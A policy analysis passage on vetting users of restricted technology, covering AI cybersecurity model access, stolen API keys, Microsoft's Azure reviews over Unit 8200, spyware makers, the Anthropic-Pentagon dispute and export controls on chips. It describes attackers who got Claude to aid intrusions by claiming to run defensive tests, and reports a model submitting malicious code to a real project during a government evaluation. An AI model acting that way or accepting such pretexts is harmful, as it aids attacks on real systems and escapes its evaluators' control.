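Someone who can't pass a review, or doesn't want to try, may be able to buy access from a reseller. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs send requests to a hosted model, and a reseller sells the use of accounts it has opened or stolen.

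The agency didn't estimate how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models, so its warning doesn't show how much misuse better account checks would prevent. It also wrote that the tools mainly made typical attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, without giving them new capabilities. That fits resale of ordinary accounts better than a leak from the restricted tiers, but it doesn't rule out a leak.

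Some resold access is stolen from legitimate customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys, the long passwords that programs send with each request, belonging to paying customers of its hosted OpenAI models. The group had built software that let other people use the keys to produce images the service prohibited. Microsoft had discovered the misuse in July, and it later cancelled the group's access and took over a website the group relied on. Checking the customers' identity or purpose would not have helped, because the customers were victims.

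Approved security accounts are more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones because their filters are weaker, so OpenAI and Anthropic now both attach account-security rules to approval. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, while organisations can instead attest that they have equivalent protection. Anthropic requires Defense users to replace API keys at least every seven days. Someone who stole a key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average, compared with months or years for a key that never expires. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier.

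Resellers who open their own accounts present a different problem, as Anthropic found with the three Chinese companies that copied Claude's answers for training. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks, so an employee who looked at a single account might see nothing wrong. Anthropic said it caught the largest of the three campaigns while it was still running, but by then that campaign had collected more than 13 million exchanges.

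Individual hacking campaigns have also lasted a long time. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnamese targets. In September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the activity and banning accounts as it identified them. By then, the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few.

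Ten days is fast compared with the years an export case can take, and Anthropic could stop the group without permission from a court or a foreign government. But ten days was still too slow to protect the organisations the group had already broken into. Published cases can't show the typical delay, because they leave out undetected campaigns.

### What a log shows about intent

The attackers in the September case told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. A log would record that claim and the commands that followed, but a real attack and an authorised test can use identical commands. The difference is that an authorised tester has an agreement with the system's owner, which the model has no access to.

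Identity checks make logs more useful, even when few applicants are refused. If an account belongs to a verified testing firm, an investigator can call the firm and ask for the contract, and an impostor would have to produce one. An anonymous account holder can claim to do the same work without providing evidence.

Restricting access also makes alarms harder to interpret. Few members of the public have a good reason to write software that breaks into a computer, so a request for it deserves attention, but professional testers write such software every day. As an invented example, suppose a company has 5,000 approved users, 10 of whom intend misuse, and each month its monitor flags 80% of the misusers and 20% of the honest testers. It would flag 8 misusers and 998 honest testers, so an investigator would have to review about 126 flagged users for each misuser found.

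Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent" in all its tiers, but a careful misuser won't reveal that intent. A stronger rule would tie access to particular targets. Anthropic already requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. If licensees had to register the systems they had permission to test, software could flag attacks on any others. OpenAI hopes for better "approved-use scoping", which may mean something similar. The list would also have to be accurate, but testers often discover during the work that a client's systems connect to someone else's.

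Another approach is to give people the results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos scan their code. They receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on the same principle. This reduces the need to guess users' intent, since they can't make most harmful requests. Some need remains, because an attacker could use a detailed description of a flaw against other people who run the same code.

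Logs also cover only what happens on the provider's system. If a user asks for working code that demonstrates a software flaw, the provider can see that it supplied the code but not whether the user then gave it to the software's maker or used it against a hospital.

Vetting users assumes that any harmful intent is theirs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that would pass any sensible review, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Checking the user's identity does not prevent a model from doing this.

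### The price of reading the logs

An AI company can study misuse afterwards only if it keeps the conversations, and many business customers choose zero data retention, under which the company keeps none. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations with this arrangement were ineligible. Under the current rules, retention is the default for everyone in the programme, and Anthropic's staff must be able to review what its automated monitors flag. Amazon's Bedrock, a platform through which businesses use Claude, does not yet support this human review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join.

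LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from a French trade publication, describes restricted access as a bargain in which users accept closer surveillance in exchange for a model without its usual filters. This surveillance is risky for security teams because their conversations may contain private source code, the results of tests on clients' networks and descriptions of unfixed flaws. An attacker who obtained such records from hundreds of organisations that run critical software would know where to strike. A company that keeps logs to catch misuse therefore needs to protect them, including from its own staff and vendors.

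A provider can reduce the risk by having software scan every conversation and letting people read only the flagged ones, deleting records after a fixed period, and logging which employee opened which file. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would keep the records out of a central store, but the provider would need a guarantee that a licensee under suspicion couldn't delete or alter them.

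Anthropic also makes an exception for organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos, which can use the programme for internal work with nothing stored. Automated filters can still block a request as it arrives, but if someone stole an organisation's credentials, or an employee misused the model in a way the filters missed, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to review. The exemption therefore gives up part of the protection that hosting adds and leaves Anthropic relying on its original decision to approve the organisation, though some of these organisations may have excellent reasons for secrecy and deserve more trust than most.

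## Customers the licensor cannot observe: armies and intelligence services

When a defence ministry buys cloud storage or access to an AI model, the supplier can easily confirm who the customer is. Reviewing the end use is harder, because an honest description of it may be a state secret, and an army has a better reason for secrecy than almost any security company. Meta could learn that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama because the researchers published papers about it. Intelligence officers rarely publish their work, so a licensor is less likely to learn this way how they use a model.

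A government also has powers that an ordinary licensee lacks. A supplier's employee with a security clearance may commit a crime by telling head office what the customer is doing. The government may be able to punish a supplier that objects to a use. If the supplier withdraws, a customer with a defence budget can usually find a competitor to take the contract.

### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft sells the Israeli Ministry of Defense software, AI services such as translation, and storage on its cloud platform, Azure. The same terms that bind other customers prohibit the ministry from conducting mass surveillance of civilians. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. Internal Microsoft data linked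 several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, according to a later AP report published by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

Microsoft reviewed the matter itself and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

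Microsoft also acknowledged in the announcement that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. According to Fortune, Microsoft did not answer when reporters asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. So "no evidence" meant that the reviewers had found no breach through Microsoft's staff and files. That finding is weaker than it sounds if the people who knew about a breach weren't free to mention it.

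On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure since 2022. According to Berger's summary of the report in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025), the unit had concluded that its own computers couldn't hold an entire population's calls, and by July 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was stored on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the calls had helped officers plan airstrikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a comparison of three technology companies by the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

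### The second review

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft followed two conflicting principles. It would not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it would not look at a customer's content to check whether the customer was using its technology for that purpose.

The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never listened to a call or opened one of the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported elements of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions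 concerned.

Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of its sources "had information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. But the evidence he described had been in the company's own records. The two reviews drew on similar material but reached different conclusions, probably because the newspaper had told the second team what to look for.

Some of that evidence might have raised questions much earlier. Ordinary telephone audio takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so if calls filled half of the 11,500 terabytes, they would run to about 200 million hours. A cloud company normally knows how much storage it bills for, and Microsoft's data also tied subscriptions to an intelligence unit whose job is to intercept communications. Those facts would have justified asking the customer for an explanation, without opening any files. They wouldn't have proved mass surveillance,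 since armies also store plenty of drone footage and ordinary paperwork.

The privacy rule itself is easier to defend. Hospitals, newspapers and other governments rely on the same promise, and a provider that opened one customer's files after a press report would find it harder to refuse the next demand. AI companies, by contrast, generally insist on keeping logs for their restricted cybersecurity models. A defence ministry would probably not accept that condition for its intelligence files.

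Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes a partial solution to this problem. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This is a sensible way to treat a licensee that the licensor can't inspect, because the licensee has the information and must produce it or lose the service.

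### What the local staff knew

The first review may have failed because Microsoft employees withheld information from the reviewers. IHRB reports that engineers in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, had worked directly with the unit to build a separate area of Azure to its specifications. According to IHRB, these engineers, who knew the most about the work, were the least forthcoming with the first reviewers.

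A team from Microsoft's global management went to Israel in spring 2026 to examine the local sales office. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a claim that the Israeli managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The country manager, Alon Haimovich, then left, along with several governance managers. Microsoft has not publicly accused him of anything. Its announcement, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), praised the growth of the business under him and said he was moving on to a new career in technology and AI.

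If the claim is true, the problem resembles the one at Super Micro, where prosecutors say a senior salesman worked against the company's compliance staff. Haimovich had a strong record of selling to governments, and Globes' sources think Microsoft promoted him partly for that reason. In Israel, though, secrecy law could also have given honest employees a reason to keep quiet.

Microsoft's five follow-up steps partly address this:

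- a better review before it signs national-security contracts
- a review of how it oversees staff security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
- regular reviews of its acceptable-use policies as a customer's work or the political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean and when to raise a question
- more ways for employees to report concerns, including anonymously

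The second and fifth steps seem the most useful, because they could help the people who already have information get it to headquarters. But an anonymous channel won't help much if a cleared employee believes that using it is illegal. The third step addresses the risk that a contract for ordinary storage can turn into something else years after anyone reviewed it. None of the five steps lets Microsoft see what the customer stores.

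Outsiders know little about how thorough the second review was. The Decoder criticised the final summary for leaving out the staff departures and noted that nobody had examined the data itself. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), a coalition of rights groups was still asking Microsoft in December 2026 to publish the full factual findings it had promised.

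### What the shutdown achieved

Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's article, which is quick for a dispute with a government. But it announced the review on 15 August, so Unit 8200 had weeks to prepare. An Israeli official told the Associated Press the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Other officials said the unit had backed up its data before losing access, and Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

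A government has reason to play down the effect of such a sanction, but at least one document suggests that the effect was real. In an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of phone calls. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative later wrote that the Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. The backup therefore seems to have been incomplete or inaccessible to the Shin Bet.

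The same document shows a drawback of the shutdown. Recordings from a mass-surveillance system can also be evidence against someone accused of taking part in a massacre, and the defence is now disputing whether prosecutors can authenticate the copies. No court had ruled on this by mid-October 2026.

The shutdown was also narrow. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the unit from moving the same work to one of them. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had since moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, whose contracts with Israel reportedly make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, Microsoft's enforcement moved some of the work to suppliers with less power to stop it.

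### Spyware makers that vet their customers

A company that sells software for secretly breaking into phones has to rely more on customer review than Microsoft does, because Microsoft could say that storage has thousands of harmless uses. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, which can read messages on an infected phone and switch on its microphone. NSO sells only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and the Israeli defence ministry must license each export.

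NSO's own review includes a human-rights assessment of the buyer. In its first transparency report, published in June 2021, NSO said it had rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals over the previous year because of human-rights concerns, and had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016. It also said it could not see whom its customers targeted, but that customers had to disclose this if NSO investigated them.

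Researchers have found many spyware targets who were neither terrorists nor criminals. In 2016 Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2022 it reported, with the campaign group Access Now, that someone had used NSO's Pegasus spyware on 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. NSO has often disputed researchers' findings, and it says it investigates credible reports of abuse and cuts off customers who abuse the product.

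Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 campaign against about 1,400 devices, whose owners included journalists and activists. In December 2024 an American judge held that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

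The ruling concerned how NSO got into the phones and didn't settle which targets were legitimate. But testimony in the case indicated that a customer did little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. This makes it harder to believe that the company could not have detected misuse. A supplier that designs and maintains such a system could presumably make it check numbers against a list or keep a record for an outside inspector, although intelligence services might then refuse to buy it.

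The English case is more favourable to NSO's review. In 2021 the High Court found it more likely than not that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, two of her lawyers and three of her staff. The sheikh rejected the findings. In August 2020 Cherie Blair, an adviser to NSO, phoned one of the lawyers to warn her that somebody might have misused the software against her. NSO said it then shut down the customer's system. It also changed Pegasus so that customers could no longer target British numbers.

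Of these cases, this one comes closest to a licensor finding misuse, acting on it and warning the victim. It isn't clear how NSO learned of the hacking, and a Citizen Lab researcher noticed it independently at about the same time. Blocking British numbers was a stronger remedy than another promise from the customer, but it protected only people who had those numbers.

Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, presented itself as a more careful alternative to NSO. Its terms forbade customers to target journalists or activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. The users included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within about a week, news reports said Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy.

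In June 2025 the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that the intelligence services had put Casarini under surveillance with legal authorisation. It found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used its system against him, and had ended the contracts because they declined. Italian officials replied that the check would have exposed secret work to a foreign company, and said both sides had agreed to end the contracts. A few days later Citizen Lab confirmed that someone had used Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist, but it didn't identify which customer was responsible.

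Graphite keeps a log of each use. According to the committee, the log is stored on the customer's server, where Paragon can't read it and the customer can't delete it. This is a clever compromise for a secret customer because it preserves the evidence without showing it to the supplier. But someone outside the intelligence service still has to be allowed to read the log. The committee examined the services' records, which Paragon could not do, but the public still doesn't know who hacked the journalists.

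The Italian case also raises a problem that better evidence wouldn't solve. Italian law apparently allowed the surveillance of Casarini, while Paragon's terms ruled out targets like him. A licensor whose terms are stricter than the law will sometimes have to forbid a government from doing something legal.

### Claude and "any lawful use"

The US military objected to such limits in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude reached military users partly through Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir. Maven analyses satellite and drone images and flags possible targets.

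Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

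The government held that the military should be free to use the models for every lawful purpose. In effect, Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers would set the limits, and the supplier would have no further say. There is a good argument for this. Voters can't remove an AI company's executives, and those executives don't see the intelligence behind military decisions. An army would also find it awkward to fight a war under different rules from each supplier. Henderson and Lemley preferred legislatures to licence terms partly for the first of these reasons.

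Amodei replied that current AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the rules needed to keep such uses within international law don't exist yet. If a use is lawful only because legislators haven't considered it, a promise to obey the law adds no protection. Berger makes a related argument about Microsoft. He doubts that courts or officials will reliably restrain a security service in wartime, so a supplier may be one of the few outside checks on it. But he worries about how well companies can judge such questions, and expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers that might suddenly cut them off.

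The department then punished Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

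The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems presented a security risk covered by procurement law. This gives the government a powerful response to a supplier's conditions, because it can exclude the supplier from government systems and from the work contractors do for the government. The holding doesn't make such conditions unlawful, so a company can still insist on them if it is prepared to lose the business.

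### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's refusal, the United States began attacking Iran. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using an AI platform that ran Claude. That same day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).

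He added that the use would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. That may be right, but he could hardly have checked it for this strike. He was relying on what he knew of the military's procedures, much as an exporter relies on a buyer's certificate.

The rule may also permit more than it appears to. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so each decision could have taken much longer, but checking only whether a person approved the target doesn't show how carefully they looked. Early press reports cited officials who blamed outdated targeting data. If they are right, the deaths resulted from a terrible mistake within an approved use, and a review for forbidden purposes wouldn't have prevented it.

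Congress has more power to find out than Anthropic does. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released it by late November.

### Who found out, and did termination help?

| Case | What brought it to light | Response | Effect on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's storage on Azure | Journalists with inside sources | Microsoft disabled some services | Officials reported a backup, but some recordings became unreachable |
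| Pegasus and Princess Haya | NSO and an outside researcher, separately | NSO shut down the customer's system and blocked British numbers | The customer lost Pegasus |
| Graphite in Italy | WhatsApp and outside researchers | Paragon ended its contracts | Italy's services lost Graphite, but the journalists' hacker is still unknown |
| Claude in Maven | Press reports, with no breach established | The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal | The Pentagon can use other suppliers' models |

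Journalists and researchers uncovered most of the misuse, with help that a licensor's review team usually lacks. Members of Unit 8200 talked to reporters, WhatsApp could see attacks on its own service, and victims let Citizen Lab examine their phones. Microsoft's employees had protested for months before the company acted, but the protests alone didn't lead it to the evidence. However, the Associated Press obtained internal Microsoft data, so someone with access to the company's records may have helped expose the case.

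These cases probably make internal reviews look worse than they are. Newspapers publish the misuse they find, but the public may never hear about it when NSO refuses a government or quietly disconnects one. NSO says it refused 15% of deals, which could have prevented a lot of misuse, but outsiders can't check which governments it turned away or what they bought instead.

Termination worked best where the licensor controlled something the customer couldn't quickly replace, such as access to particular recordings or a working method of breaking into phones. It was less effective against a customer that had time to copy its data. A licensor could improve its position by settling the terms of an investigation before the sale. The contract could require records that the customer can't alter, name an independent inspector with the necessary clearance, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach.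 Paragon did something close to this when it ended its Italian contracts without proving who had hacked Cancellato. But a government that expects to need secrecy may choose a supplier that doesn't ask for these terms.

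## What reviews change overall, and what they cost

Journalists, auditors and prosecutors uncovered most of what the public knows about end-use reviews, and they were looking for failures. Their findings show how reviews go wrong, but not whether there would have been more misuse without the reviews.

### The missing comparison

People who give up on an application because lying on it seems too risky leave no record. Investigators also don't choose their cases at random. GAO, for example, picked ethics boards whose paperwork looked light, and prosecutors presumably prefer large cases that they can prove. Both problems make reviews look worse than they are. But the most skilful misusers are also missing from the record, which makes reviews look better than they are, and nobody knows which error is larger.

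To measure the overall effect of reviews, a researcher would need to know what the same people would have done with the technology if nobody had reviewed them. Licensors seldom leave a group unreviewed for comparison, so the evidence has to come from less direct methods.

Covert tests like GAO's can measure how often reviewers refuse a bad application, because the investigators know it is false. Random inspections can measure misuse among licensees who were approved. If a licensor inspected at random before and after it tightened its vetting, a fall in violations would suggest the change had helped. Neither method covers people who never applied.

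A licensor could also introduce a new check for a randomly chosen group of customers first, then for the rest six months later. A difference in misuse between the two groups during those six months would probably be due to the check.

Prices can reveal some of the deterrence that inspections miss. If unapproved buyers pay three times the normal price, many sellers must be unable or unwilling to supply them. But the premium doesn't show how many buyers paid it or what they did with the goods.

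Finally, investigators could compare reviewed and unreviewed routes, for instance by recording which AI model each hacker used. This evidence would be hard to interpret because, if vetted models rarely turned up, vetting might have stopped attackers or only sent them to unvetted models.

### Russia: less trade at higher prices

Some of the best evidence on export controls comes from trade with Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition of countries gradually banned exports of many products but not of similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. In *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2024) studied 772 kinds of machinery and electronics that 40 countries sold to Russia. They used the selling countries' statistics because Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade figures.

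| Average monthly exports to Russia | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned products, from sanctioning countries | $2.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Sanctioned products, from other countries | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Unsanctioned products, from sanctioning countries | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Unsanctioned products, from other countries | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |

Total exports of sanctioned products to Russia fell by 27%. Exports of unsanctioned products stayed at about $1.4 billion a month, which suggests that the war economy alone didn't cause the fall. Other countries replaced about $0.8 billion (38%) of the $2.1 billion that Russia lost each month from the sanctioning countries. Secret shipments don't appear in these figures, so the true fall may be smaller.

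The controls seem to have had more effect on goods used to make weapons. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) tracked 50 kinds of war-critical goods for the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute. The value of Russia's imports of these goods was down by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms factories needed more of them.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that other countries had fully replaced two-thirds of Russia's strategic products. They counted products, whereas Risinger and Hilgenstock added up dollars, so both findings can be true. If 20 of 30 products recover and the ten most expensive collapse, total imports can still halve.

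Dollar totals can also hide a shortage. Fortune (2025) reported that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price doubled. According to the same Bank of Finland research, Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose by 87% for Russia and 9% for other customers. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found higher prices even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions, and concluded that sanctions had limited Russia's access.

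The size of Russia's premium depends heavily on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war. They make no claim about causes, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021.

A high price doesn't always stop a determined government from buying. Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools and their parts rose despite a premium of nearly 300% on the Chinese ones. For small components the premium may hardly matter, because an army will still build a million-dollar missile if $50 worth of its chips costs $200 instead.

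### China: scarce chips, openly on sale

The premium on banned AI hardware is higher in China. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. Five months earlier, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were repurposing gaming hardware.

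These are mostly asking prices, and American controls aren't the only cause, because China's government has at times discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. But a premium this large would be hard to explain if smuggling were easy. At five to six times the price, a Chinese company gets a fifth or a sixth of the computing that an American rival gets for the same money, which is a serious handicap when training a large model on thousands of chips. The premium matters much less to a weapons laboratory that needs one server and can evidently find one.

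The routes also affect one another. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that renting abroad was becoming harder as black-market prices surged. Later in November, Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s had gone on sale after an American rule on remote access. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

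China's own chip industry hasn't made up the difference. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its machines could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, or about eight times as much if the Chinese site is at the top of that range.

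Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that Chinese companies were getting round the controls partly by using weaker chips more efficiently, citing a Tencent model that ran on chips the United States didn't then restrict. Efficiency gains also help companies with more chips, so they don't necessarily close the gap between the United States and China. But if a particular misuse needs only a fixed amount of computing, it becomes easier every year regardless of which country is ahead.

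### Separating a ban from a review

This evidence shows that export controls can make goods scarcer and more expensive. We can learn much less from it about end-use reviews, because officials rarely have to judge a buyer's intentions in these cases. The United States denies nearly all licences for the restricted goods Russia wants and bans the sale of B300s to China.

Huawei's shortage is also mainly a supply problem. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and China can't yet make enough. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, even if export enforcement failed so badly that Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory.

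Quantity also matters more than vetting in the policy on the H200, the chip that the United States began to license for China case by case in January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that exporting three million H200s that year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal roughly 37 data centres the size of the one in Inner Mongolia. Even if every buyer were honest about its plans, China's total capacity would still grow enormously. The policy limits that growth by capping shipments at half of what American customers receive, which customer checks cannot do.

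Actual sales were much smaller. In September, Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had sent its first AI chips to China after months of near-zero market share.

If sales grow, comparing what approved and unapproved Chinese buyers pay for the same H200 could help isolate the effect of the review. This would be more informative than comparing American and Chinese prices, because that difference reflects the ban, the cap and demand together. If approved buyers freely resold their chips, competition would shrink the gap between the two groups, so a gap that stayed wide would probably mean the vetting and conditions were keeping chips from unapproved buyers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

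### Open models set a time limit

Someone turned away by an AI company can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months in July (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On general benchmarks, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model about three months behind.

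| Source | Published | Ability | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

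The methods differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

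Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. If a lag of six to seven months applied to it, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive in October or November 2026. This estimate is only rough, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

A misuser who waits for an open-weight substitute may find it more convenient than the original, and no company can monitor or withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a safety group's evaluation. When another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2.

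So restricted access mostly delays this kind of misuse. AISI calls the delay "preparation time" for defenders, and its value depends on how they use it. Suppose attackers with a new model could exploit 1,000 flaws, and defenders with early access repair 100 a month. A six-month delay would leave 400 flaws unrepaired, compared with 700 after a three-month delay.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, send it to users and get them to install it, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. They can also isolate old machines that nobody can update, which would help against flaws that no one has found yet.

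A delay can help with each new generation of models. If companies restrict each one at first, defenders could always be about half a year ahead. But the lead lasts only as long as open models stay behind, and AISI's July figure for that gap was already below the six to ten months of most of 2025.

### What honest applicants pay

Reviews take time even when they change nothing. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-running Irish study of how people with intellectual disabilities age. The university's ethics committee asked for minor amendments to the study's fourth round and approved it in two months. The researchers then needed approval from 48 more boards at the organisations that support the participants.

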